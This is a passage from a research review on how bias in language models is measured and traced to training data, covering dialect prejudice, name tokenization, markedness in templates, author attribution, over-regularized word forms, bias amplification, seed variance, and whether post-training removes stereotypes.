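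The standard version generally got better ratings whether or not the models compared the two versions side by side, and the few reversals were on traits such as determination, where the gap had been close to zero. This is evidence that models apply the association even when they aren't prompted to compare. But the side-by-side format probably makes the difference in ratings larger, because when two tweets have the same meaning, dialect is almost the only thing left to base different ratings on. Hawon Jeong and colleagues had reported in 2025 that pairwise comparison amplifies the biased preferences of models that grade text, which suggests that the amplification has little to do with dialect in particular. No single number can therefore describe how biased a model is against a dialect, though the larger, side-by-side measurement is probably the one that matters for hiring.

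A preference for formal writing may also explain part of the gap. The prompts asked about the tweet's content, and the largest gaps in the separate ratings were on articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which describe a text at least as well as they describe its author. Such a preference would explain the smaller gaps on intelligence and laziness less well.

Labelling each tweet's dialect widened the side-by-side gaps further in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Hofmann and colleagues had earlier found milder overt bias, but they named a race and supplied no tweet, whereas the labelled prompts named a dialect and included the tweet. The two findings therefore don't contradict each other much, though Kondapally and colleagues say they do.

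Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had given the standard one. This narrowed the gap on half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it on eight when the model rated them side by side. Correcting the separate ratings evidently did not remove whatever produces the side-by-side ones.

### Names that come in pieces

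A name is easier to swap than a dialect, but it can be a weaker cue. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two styles. One style had more features that linguists have found more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". The four models they tested generally gave plainer replies to requests in that style, most clearly for emails, but signing the request with a man's or a woman's name had no effect.

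These pairs are less well matched than they appear. One rewritten request begins "Let's compose an email together", which asks for joint work, so the reply may differ for reasons unrelated to women. People also rated the rewritten requests as less realistic than real ones (3.84 versus 4.37 out of 5).

Changing only a name avoids that problem, but names also differ in how common they are and how many tokens they take up. White men's names appear most often in training text, and tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, tend to give common words a single token. A model may therefore receive "Nancy" as one token and a rarer name as two or three. If it treats the two names differently, the cause could be the race each name suggests, its frequency or its number of tokens.

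In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) sorted 686 first names by race or ethnicity, sex and number of tokens, so that they could separate the effect of race from that of token count. They took BERT, an older Google model, and trained it to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer should not depend on anyone's name. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer when that answer contained a particular word. When the person in the question was named Nichelle, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". They repeated this for hundreds of words to build a profile of each name.

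They then took two groups of names at a time and assigned each profile to the group whose average it was closer to. In most comparisons nearly all of the assignments were right, whereas about half would be right if the groups made no difference. The method perfectly separated Black women's names from White women's names when all of them were single tokens. It also separated one-token from three-token names among Black women's names. Race and the number of tokens therefore each mattered when the other was held constant. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2.

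The near-perfect scores mean that the two groups of profiles are easy to separate, but the differences may be too small to matter, and the scores do not show which group the model treats worse. The groups were also not matched for frequency, so one-token White names may still have been more common than one-token Black names. Retraining BERT on questions with names spread evenly across the groups barely helped, and An and Rudinger infer that much of the difference comes from pre-training.

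The racial gap in how tokenizers split names is no smaller in newer ones. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) checked nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers used by current language models. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear link to one group, 47.2% of White-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated names. The figure was 64.8% for White men's names and 12.1% for Black women's. Frequency and length explained some of the gap, but after adjusting for both, a Black-associated name still had only 0.42 times the odds of being a single token that a White-associated name had. Swapping a typical White man's name for a typical Black woman's name therefore probably changes the number of tokens too.

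To test whether this affects what a model computes, Nayeem and Rafiei paired names from the same racial and gender group. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three, as "Emily" and "Emilee" might be. The two names were similar in length and in frequency among Florida voters. The researchers then read the probabilities of various adjectives from a middle layer of three small open models. On average, the one-token names shifted about 0.03 of probability towards words such as "excellent" in text about a fellowship, but about 0.02 towards words such as "worried" in a clinical assessment, so the shift was not simply in their favour.

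The shifts differed between models, and by the final layer those for hiring and clinical assessment had reversed. A researcher therefore can't correct for token count by subtracting a fixed amount, and comparing names with the same number of tokens is safer. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that token count causes the shifts. Two names that are equally common among voters may appear in training text at very different rates.

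### When the swapped sentence is a strange one

Names and groups also appear in different kinds of text, so a swap can turn an ordinary sentence into one that hardly anybody would write, even if the names or words are equally common. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* when they inserted six racial labels into sentence templates, including one about "a splendid show" of some group's heritage. They had ten models classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. On one of their three sets of templates, most of the models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups. All ten were also less likely than average to mistake such sentences for positive ones.

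Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that this result is a measurement artefact rather than prejudice against White people, which would be surprising in models that learned mostly from text written in majority-White countries. The artefact would come from markedness, the habit of mentioning a trait only when it is unexpected. For example, "male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse", and American writers mention a "Black president" but rarely a "White president". A template that inserts "White" therefore produces text of a kind that is rare in the training data, and the error rates may rise for that reason alone.

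They acknowledge that this is a conjecture. Testing it properly would mean training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race equally often. They found similar oddities for other groups that writers treat as the default in gender and sexuality, which supports the idea. But sentences about African Americans often showed the same pattern as sentences about White people, and markedness doesn't obviously explain that.

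If they are right, the artefact can hide a bias as well as create one. A test that compares "Black" with "White" sentences would understate prejudice against Black people, because the strange wording lowers the scores for White people too. Adding an unlabelled version, such as "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO" and "a Black CEO", would partly fix this. The unlabelled version is an imperfect stand-in for the White one, because writers also use it for other people.

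The dialect experiments are less exposed to this objection. Their prompts name no race, and the African American English comes from real tweets. The artificial half of each pair is the translation into standard English, which preserves typing errors such as "testtomorrow". Hofmann and colleagues also used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which involve no translation. They compared the adjective scores from these tweets with those from the translated pairs and found correlations of 0.70 to 0.83 for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, but only 0.19 for GPT-3.5. The stereotypes GPT-3.5 appears to have therefore depend a good deal on the choice of tweets.

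### Authors of equal fame

Another approach is to compare real people who are alike in a respect that could otherwise skew the result, instead of changing a name or dialect. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did this with AttriBench, a test in which a model has to say who wrote a quotation. Models recognize famous authors more often, and in the original collection of quotations the average White man had about three times as many Google results as the average Black woman. The researchers therefore matched authors by the number of Google results for their names. One of their two datasets has 742 authors in each of four groups (Black women, Black men, White women and White men), and the other has 831 authors in each of four racial groups.

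The gaps remained across 11 models. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right author for about a quarter of the quotations in the first dataset, but their accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher for White men than for any other group. In the second dataset, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors.

Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarize the context in which each quotation was written, without asking who wrote it. GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47.1% of White men's quotations and 63.9% of Black women's. On average across the models, they named nobody 10 percentage points more often for quotations by Black men or White women than for those by White men, and 15 points more often for those by Black women.

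The researchers call this suppression, but omitting a name is reasonable when a model hasn't learned who wrote the quotation. They tested this by including the author's name in the prompt, among four other quotations with their authors. GPT-5.1 then failed to name the right author for 3.6% of White men's quotations and 3.9% of Black women's. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 15.1% and 25.6%. So most of GPT-5.1's omissions seem to come from missing knowledge, while Llama 4 Maverick fails to name some authors more often than others even when the prompt includes their names.

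Matching by fame rules out the simplest explanation, that the White men in the test were better known. The number of Google results is a crude measure of fame, but in the two datasets it correlated at 0.85 and 0.77 with counts of the same names in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. A well-known author's quotation might still be obscure, so for 3,188 of the quotations, Berman and colleagues also counted the web pages that contained both the full quotation and the author's name. The averages were similar for all four groups, and slightly higher for Black women than for White men. The cause is therefore unlikely to be that White men's quotations are repeated more often on the web.

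Authors differ in more than fame, though. Two people with equal numbers of search results may have written in different centuries, or one may be a novelist and the other a politician whose name is mostly in the news. Names that several people share also inflate the counts, perhaps more for some groups than for others. When a model cannot reliably identify an author, it may name a White man because so many quoted authors are White men, much as GPT-4 turned an unusual name into a common one when it decoded ciphers. That would raise its accuracy for White men even if it had learned every group's work equally well. Recording the race and sex of the authors named in wrong answers would test this. Attaching different names to the same quotation in the prompt would show whether the name itself affects who gets credit.

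## Comparing mistakes with the training text

Young children learning English often say "comed" or "thinked". Adults almost never do, so the children are probably not repeating something they heard. Psychologists have long taken these over-regular forms as evidence that children learn a rule for adding "-ed". Children also rarely combine the irregular and regular patterns into "camed", or treat a regular verb as irregular by saying "pang" for "pinged", which supports the same conclusion.

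A language model's use of "thinked" is evidence that it has learned the same "-ed" rule as a child only if the word never appeared in its training text. Anyone can check this by searching the text if the developer has released it, which isn't possible for everything a child has heard.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a small neural network that turned verbs into their past tenses without any explicit rules. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network performed very badly, and that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, showed that a modern network avoids most of the faults Pinker and Prince had listed, and reported that it also handles invented verbs much as people do. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, then trained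 the same design 20 times from different random starting points. All the networks learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlation with people's answers on the regular forms of invented verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. A rule-based model published by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes in 2003 matched people better on six of eight measures.

### Is "thinked" in the training text?

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on 7.7 billion words of web text. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) searched that text for the over-regular forms of 92 irregular verbs and found all 92. GPT-2 does sometimes write such forms, including "builded", "shaked" and "sitted", at least when it can pick less probable words. Because these forms were all in its training text, they are not strong evidence that it learned a rule.

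Matches for "shaked" in the training text are not evidence that GPT-2 copied the word. GPT-2 may have been trained on a few examples of it and still have formed it from "shake" and "-ed". The matches only rule out the argument that GPT-2 must have formed it this way because the word was missing from the training text.

Invented words can also appear in a model's training text, so researchers need to search for them there before treating them as new. In 1958, Jean Berko showed that children who had never heard the word "wug" could form its plural, "wugs". McCoy and colleagues listed 1,339 nonsense words with the same pattern (consonant, vowel, consonant) and found every one in GPT-2's training text, because part of that text lists all possible three-letter sequences. The text also contained the plurals of 57% of these words.

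GPT-2 wrote some words that appear nowhere in its training text or its prompt, such as "752th" instead of "752nd". This is better evidence of a rule than "thinked", because GPT-2 cannot have copied the whole form. But it doesn't prove that GPT-2 used a rule, because it would make the same mistake if it tended to write "th", the most common ending, after a number.

Other new words suggest that GPT-2 makes words in more than one way. It wrote "LHAWs" as the plural of "LHAW", an abbreviation that appeared earlier in the passage but never in training. McCoy and colleagues take this as a case of adding an ending to a stem, because GPT-2 had no chance to learn that "LHAW" was similar to any other word. But after a prompt about bullfighters containing the Spanish word "torero", GPT-2 wrote "tornro" and "tearingros". It had apparently treated "tore" as part of the verb "tear" and replaced it with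 "torn" and "tearing". No rule of English adds "-ro" to a verb, so this looks like analogy with known words.

Language models copy their training text often enough that researchers can't rule out copying as the source of a mistake without checking. GPT-2 occasionally reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words from its training text. Three smaller models trained on Wikipedia generated text in which only 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were absent from the training text, compared with 6% in Wikipedia articles the models had not seen. But most sequences of five or more words were new, and the very long copied passages tended to come from text that occurred many times in training. A mistake in a passage that was repeated many times is therefore more likely to have been copied than one in a passage that appeared once.

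### Rules against analogies

A model that produces a new word has generalized, but it may have done so by rule or by analogy. To distinguish the two, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied nouns that English forms from adjectives with "-ness" or "-ity", such as "selfishness" and "availability", in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024). They used GPT-J, an open language model, because its training text, the Pile, is public.

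The researchers extracted adjectives and the nouns formed from them from the Pile, then fitted two simple models of human word formation to these pairs. The rule-based model, from Albright and Hayes, learns rules such as "after '-tive', add '-ity'" and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The analogy-based model stores all the examples and chooses the ending whose examples are most similar overall to the new word. Each model had two versions, one that counted every distinct word once and one that counted every occurrence.

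The researchers then invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occur in the Pile. For each one, they recorded which noun GPT-J considered more probable, averaging over 12 prompts. The simple models matched GPT-J's choices this often:

| Adjective ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
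|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The first two rows can't support one explanation over the other. Nearly all adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness", so a rule and a comparison with similar words both give "-ness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary more, and the rule-based and analogy-based models agreed on only 54% of those invented words, so the other 46% can help tell the explanations apart. Many earlier studies concluded that language models use rules because the models made verbs agree with their subjects, but that pattern is so regular that correct answers couldn't distinguish a rule from an analogy.

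The models disagreed on the noun form of the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule-based model produced "pepulativity" because it had learned that "-ity" is reliable after "-tive". The analogy-based model that counted distinct words also produced "pepulativity", because more adjectives in "-lative" take "-ity" than "-ness" (88 against 27). But a similar word, "manipulativeness", occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for "manipulativity", so the version that counted occurrences produced "pepulativeness", as did GPT-J.

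That version matched GPT-J best on both variable endings. Its lead over the better rule-based version was about one word in 50 on "-ive", which is not statistically significant, and about two in 50 on "-ous", which is. Even the best of the four versions failed to predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices.

For all ten adjective endings that Hofmann and colleagues examined, GPT-J favoured the established noun more strongly if the noun occurred more than 100 times in the Pile than if it occurred ten times or fewer. The increase was smallest for the most regular endings, as expected if GPT-J forms nouns by analogy. Hofmann and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-J formed nouns like "selfishness" by rule, its confidence in them should not depend on how often they occurred. The results therefore count against the idea that it uses a rule for the regular endings and analogy for the rest.

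The researchers' conclusion that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule seems too strong. A model could have a general rule and also remember common words, and training on prediction should raise the probability of common words in any case. The result does show that GPT-J keeps information about individual nouns even where a rule would be enough.

People seem to generalize differently from language models. When 22 native speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives, the analogy-based model that counted distinct words matched their majority choice best, at 76% for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-4 matched it only 44% and 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. People apparently treat "manipulativeness" as one word among many, however often they have read it, while language models weight it by how often it occurs. If models learn about social groups in the same way,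 one story repeated many times could influence them more than a dozen different stories that each appear once. Nobody seems to have tested this with the same method. Such a test would need an open training text and a rival model of how stereotypes spread to new people.

### Numbers that occur inside other numbers

Frequent words can also raise a model's probabilities where they should have no effect. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial language of only the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English. They chose how common each number was, so they could compare a model's probabilities with the true ones, which nobody can do for English as a whole.

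When all the numbers were equally common, the models gave most of them fairly accurate probabilities. But they gave too much probability to the numbers from one to ten and to multiples of ten, and most of all to "one". These numbers often appear within longer ones, as "one" does in "three hundred and forty one".

A model could make the number "one" too probable because many longer numbers also end with that word. About 1.1 million numbers in the language begin with "one", and only "one" itself ends there. After an opening "one", the model should therefore give the end of the number a probability of about one in 1.1 million. But "one" is also the last word of about 9% of all the numbers, so the model has learned that numbers often end after it. If this slightly raises the probability of stopping after an opening "one", to one in 100,000, the number "one" becomes 11 times too probable. Ranga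 and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the models partly disregard the context in which they usually met the word.

The preference for "one" comes from the form of the text, because short numbers are built into long ones. "One" was not especially common in the data, and the model had not learned anything special about it, though a researcher who saw only the probabilities might conclude either. Words for people are also built into longer phrases, as "nurse" is in "nurse practitioner", so comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two job titles could mislead in a similar way. This is a conjecture, because these models had only 6.3 million adjustable numbers and were trained only on numerals.

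The experiment also shows that models do not learn every frequency in their training text. The models learned the pattern when a number's probability depended on its last digit, which the number's last word shows. But they treated all remainders alike when the probability depended on the remainder after division by three, which no word shows. So a model may not learn a pattern in the data unless the wording shows it. Names and pronouns show a person's sex, which makes differences between the sexes easy to learn.

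### When the output exceeds the data

A model can also show a stronger bias than its training text does. Suppose that 70% of the sentences about nurses in the training text use "she", and that a model uses "she" in 85% of the sentences it writes about nurses. Researchers call this bias amplification, and here it amounts to 15 percentage points. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, use a measure that averages such differences over every combination of group and outcome:

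amplification = average of ±[P(outcome in the output | group) − P(outcome in the data | group)].

The sign is positive if the data already link the outcome with the group, and negative if they don't. For nurses and "she", the term is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. For nurses and "he", it is −(0.15 − 0.30), which is also 0.15. If the share of "she" for engineers falls from 30% in the data to 20% in the output, both engineer terms are 0.10, and the average of all four terms is 0.125. A score of zero would mean only that the model is as biased as its data.

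Amplification is evidence against pure copying, because a model that repeated its training text in proportion would write "she" 70% of the time, not 85%. The software that picks the words can produce the extra 15 points, so amplification doesn't by itself show that the model has formed a stereotype stronger than anything in its sources.

Most systems have a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours probable words. Suppose a model has learned exactly the right probabilities for a nurse's pronoun, 0.7 for "she" and 0.3 for "he". At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares both and rescales them, so the share of "she" becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. At a temperature close to zero, it chooses "she" for every nurse. The learned probabilities are the same in each case, so researchers should look at them before they say anything about what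 the model represents. They should also check that the 70% in the training text comes from the kind of text they asked the model to write, since pronouns for nurses may differ greatly between novels and staff directories.

A shortcut can cause amplification too. Hall and colleagues studied this in networks that classify images, where they could control the bias exactly. They randomly assigned the categories in standard image collections to a positive or a negative class, then inverted some images, a change that a network can easily detect. In one setting, they inverted 80% of the negative images and 20% of the positive ones. A network that relied entirely on inversion would label every inverted image negative and every other image positive, raising the share of inverted images in the negative class from 80% to 100%.

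The networks amplified the bias whenever it was partial, since a bias that is absent or already total cannot be amplified. The effect was strongest early in training, when the networks could detect inversion but could not yet recognize the objects well, and it shrank as their accuracy improved. The smallest and largest networks amplified the bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easy to detect, while a large one has the capacity to use the group as well as the object to become more confident.

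Hall and colleagues also blended pairs of pictures so that either the object or the group was easier to see. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was clearer. When the object was clearer, the networks showed less bias than their data. This is fairly direct evidence that amplification can come from a shortcut, without any special representation of the group. A first name in a short biography is probably easier for a language model to use than scattered hints about the person's work, so language models could amplify bias in the same way. But Hall and colleagues tested only image classifiers with two classes and two groups, and they say that language models need separate study.

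Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, later worked out the mathematics for simplified linear models. They define amplification differently, by comparing the gap in error between two groups when one model learns from both with the gap when each group has its own model:

amplification = (gap in error with one shared model) / (gap in error with separate models).

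Suppose that separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14 for the two groups, and that a shared model has errors of 0.10 and 0.18. The gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08, a ratio of 2. Any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. The theory predicts that amplification can happen even if the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading cue. It also predicts that there may be a best time to stop training, and that making a model larger will not always close the gap.

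These predictions are consistent with Hall and colleagues' conclusion that the size of the effect depends on the developer's choices as well as on the data. They don't explain why a model would write "she" for 85% of nurses, because they concern a gap in error, which is different from an excess of one pronoun. Subramonian and colleagues also warn that the mechanisms may differ in nonlinear networks, which include all current language models.

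### Is harmful bias inevitable?

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that developers can't eliminate bias as long as models learn meaning only from the distribution of words, even if the size of a bias depends on how a model is trained.

Resnik argues that training rewards a language model for giving high probability to text that people wrote, and that the model could hardly do this well without picking up some of the structure in people's minds that produced the text. Because "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks," as he puts it, that structure includes prejudice as well as grammar and everyday physics.

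Resnik then gives three statements about nurses: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The second happens to be true at present and is harmless. The third also happens to be true, but it would be wrong to use it at a party to guess that a woman in a dress is a nurse. Resnik says all three are the same sort of fact to a system that learns only which words occur together. He concludes that the system has no basis for keeping the first two and dropping the third.

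Resnik doesn't expect post-training to repair this either. The people who rate a model's answers disagree about what is harmful, and standards change. The usual procedure also penalizes a model for moving too far from its pre-trained state, because without that penalty it can drift into gibberish that still earns high ratings. Developers are therefore trying to remove some of what the model learned while protecting the rest, without being able to tell the two apart. Resnik compares this to squeezing a balloon, and cites the dialect experiments, in which openly stated stereotypes became positive while the ones linked to dialect hardly changed. He would prefer systems that store a word's settled meaning separately from whatever tends to appear near it.

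The best reply is that text does reflect the difference between the three statements. Writers mention a "male nurse" as an exception, but a nurse who has nothing to do with healthcare would be a contradiction and need explaining. People also write a great deal about which assumptions are unfair, including the assumption that a woman in a hospital must be a nurse. Predicting all of this text well might require a model to learn which facts belong to a word's meaning and which inferences people object to. This objection is serious because Resnik himself stresses that models learn from long chains of indirect connections, not just from words that appear side by side.

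Resnik concedes that he has no proof against this possibility. He asks anyone who believes it for a convincing argument or for evidence beyond the model's own answers, since a model can describe the difference correctly and still make biased decisions. That demand is reasonable, but his claim remains a plausible conjecture, and "inevitable" is a strong word for a conjecture.

The word-vector studies give good support to Resnik's claim that a model trained on ordinary human text will learn social associations, and researchers can test it further by tracking word co-occurrences during training. The evidence is mixed for his claim that no adjustment to such a model can keep those associations from doing harm. In the word association tests, reasoning before answering sharply reduced bias in some models without retraining, though it didn't work for every model. Resnik also says he found it surprisingly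 hard to locate systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory, and that his conclusion might change for models trained on carefully selected text or on more than text.

Evidence from inside a model could settle part of the dispute. If researchers found that a model's activations separate a nurse's profession from a nurse's likely clothes, and that removing that separation made its decisions about people more biased, Resnik would be wrong about what word patterns can teach. If the model encoded the difference but did not use it when ranking job applicants, he would be wrong about the representation, but his worry about how the model treats applicants would still be justified.

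## Changing the training data, the seed or the prompt

A match between a model's stereotypes and its training text suggests that the text caused them, but doesn't prove it. Stereotyped sentences may also contain more common words, and a model might prefer them for that reason alone. To test for a cause, researchers have to change one thing, keep everything else the same and see whether the model behaves differently. They can change the training text, the random numbers that training starts from, the post-training data or the prompt. A new prompt costs almost nothing, but retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so experiments on training text tend to use small models or older methods.

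### Deleting newspaper articles

The most direct experiment is to delete a document, train again and measure the difference. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, did this for word vectors. They define a document's contribution to a bias as

contribution = bias score with the document − bias score without it.

The score came from the Word Embedding Association Test, which here measured whether science words lie closer to male words than arts words do. The main training text was 20 years of New York Times articles. Retraining once for every article would have taken too long, so the researchers derived a formula that estimates how removing an article would shift each word's vector. They checked the estimates by deleting groups of articles and retraining, and the estimated and actual changes matched closely (r² of at least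 0.985). Across all their experiments, 38 of the 40 groups chosen with the formula changed the score by more than chance would, compared with two of 36 random groups.

Deleting 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed the score. The articles that had done most to link science with men included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. One article that had weakened the link was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so counting how often the test's own words appear together would have missed them.

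The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the score can flip while most of the vectors stay roughly where they were. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way, and the test gives that word as much weight as any other. The experiment does prove that those articles caused the score. Deleting the 10,000 articles that had contributed most to the score in GloVe also cut the score in another program, word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11.

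### How early stereotypes appear

Researchers can also watch stereotypes form in language models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from the open models OLMo 2 and Pythia. One of its two main tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same claim about young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length.

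In OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion adjustable numbers, the score rose from 46% before training to 58% after 130,000 steps, about 7% of the way through pre-training. It was 60% at the end of pre-training and stayed there after post-training. The other models and the second test, StereoSet, showed much the same early rise and long plateau. A multiple-choice test was not useful for the early checkpoints because some models kept choosing the same answer letter, which made their bias look close to zero.

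Reading a score of 50% as "no bias" can mislead, because even an untrained model can score far from 50%. Such a model contains only random numbers and can't have learned a stereotype, yet OLMo 2 1B started at 21% on the religion pairs. This is presumably because the two sentences in a pair often split into tokens differently, which favours one of them from the start. After pre-training, the religion score was 43%, which on its own looks like a mild preference against stereotypes, but training had doubled the score. The untrained score isn't a perfect baseline either, since a quirk of the random numbers may fade as the model learns.

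To see whether the stereotypes followed the text, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly the words in each pair go together in the training data. They used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

Here P(u) and P(v) are how often each word occurs, and P(u, v) is how often the two occur within 40 words of each other. As an invented example, suppose "Italy" would appear near "lazy" 10 times by chance in a sample of text, but appears near it 40 times. The ratio is 4, so the PMI is 2. If "Italy" appears near "diligent" as often as expected by chance, that PMI is 0, and the text leans towards the stereotype by the difference, 2.

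The more the text leaned towards the stereotype in a given pair, the more likely the model was to prefer the stereotype, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training but appeared consistently from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. In OLMo, it survived post-training.

Yahia and colleagues also point out that bias scores rise with general language ability, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.96 across checkpoints. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison between pairs, because any two things that rise quickly and then level off will correlate. The comparison between pairs is still a correlation, though, since the researchers did not remove the sentences about lazy Italians and retrain the model.

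### Ten models from the same text

Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M, a smaller model, that were trained on the same text and differed only in their seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, here the model's starting numbers and the order of the training text.

| CrowS-Pairs items | Number of pairs | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
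| All | 1,677 | 48.8% | 52.8% |
| Race | 508 | 45.3% | 52.0% |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 61.3% |
| Religion | 111 | 35.1% | 40.5% |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The overall score barely changed, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19.44 percentage points. Although the models were trained on the same text, a researcher with only the lowest-scoring model might conclude that the text was free of prejudice about people's looks, while one with only the highest-scoring model might conclude that it was full of such prejudice. A single run could just as easily make a model seem to have amplified the bias in its data.

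Much of this is due to the small number of pairs, since 19.44 points is only 14 pairs out of 72. If each model's choice on each pair had been a coin toss weighted 57 to 43, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, close to the actual 5.9. The overall score looks steady because the variations across 1,677 pairs mostly cancel out. But a small category can also be stable. The religion score, from 111 pairs, varied by only about five points, so the models' preferences there seem to depend less on luck.

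The researchers then compared 25 models with the same design but different training data. The score for physical appearance varied by 15.28 points, less than it had between seeds, though the comparison is rough because these models were larger than the ten Pythia models. Some results are hard to explain. When Reddit posts were removed from one collection of text, for example, the race score went up on one test and down on the other. A model trained on a blend of two collections scored 63.5% on StereoSet, while models trained on each collection alone scored 61.0% and 61.9%. But this comparison used only one seed per collection, and the ten Pythia models had differed by almost three points on StereoSet even though they were trained on the same text.

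In at least one case, the training data probably did affect the score. A model trained on a collection called DCLM-Baseline scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs, while one trained on only the 3% of documents that a filter rated most educational scored 52.0%. The drop of about seven points is nearly twice the range between seeds, though on StereoSet the drop was only two points. Attributing smaller differences to the data will require several seeds for every version of the text.

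### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training comes last, so a developer might hope that it replaces whatever stereotypes pre-training left behind. Yahia and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They took pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and added random noise to the model's input for "Italy". The noise weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored one activation at a time to its original value and measured how much of the lost preference came back:

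recovery = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (original preference − noisy preference).

For stereotypes about gender, OLMo 2 1B's original preference was 0.241, measured as a difference in average log probability per token. Noise reduced it to 0.145, and restoring the first-layer activation for the word that names the group recovered about 70% of the drop. The key experiment swapped activations between the versions of a model before and after post-training. The swapped activations restored the preference almost exactly as well as the model's own. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, recovery at that position never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points.

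Yahia and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training preserves the model's representations of bias. The result fits that reading, but a patch between these models was almost certain to work because post-training had hardly changed them. The researchers compared matching blocks of each model's internal numbers before and after post-training, and the typical cosine similarity was between 0.987 and 0.9999, where 1 means no change in direction.

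OLMo 2 kept about 60% of its preference for gender stereotypes even with the noise. The noise may not have fully hidden which group the sentence was about. The model may also find some stereotyped words more probable whoever the sentence is about, as it might prefer "lazy" to "diligent" in any sentence, in which case part of the bias score would be unrelated to the group.

The researchers conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, which goes further than their evidence. They tested only general-purpose post-training, on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a developer who trained directly against these associations might do better. They also measured the probabilities of sentences rather than what a model says openly about a group, which the dialect experiments found post-training can greatly change.

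In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried a different intervention, which they call cross-tuning. They swapped the instruction data between two models to see whether each would take on the other's biases. They studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists have found in people. In anchoring, for example, a model asked what percentage of a budget to allocate might choose a higher figure if the question first mentions 74%.

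Researchers trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three seeds per combination, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same pre-trained base had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases came more from pre-training than from the instructions. One score measured how far a model judges valid arguments by whether their conclusions are believable. With their original instructions, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, and when the instruction sets were swapped, most of the models' scores kept the same sign.

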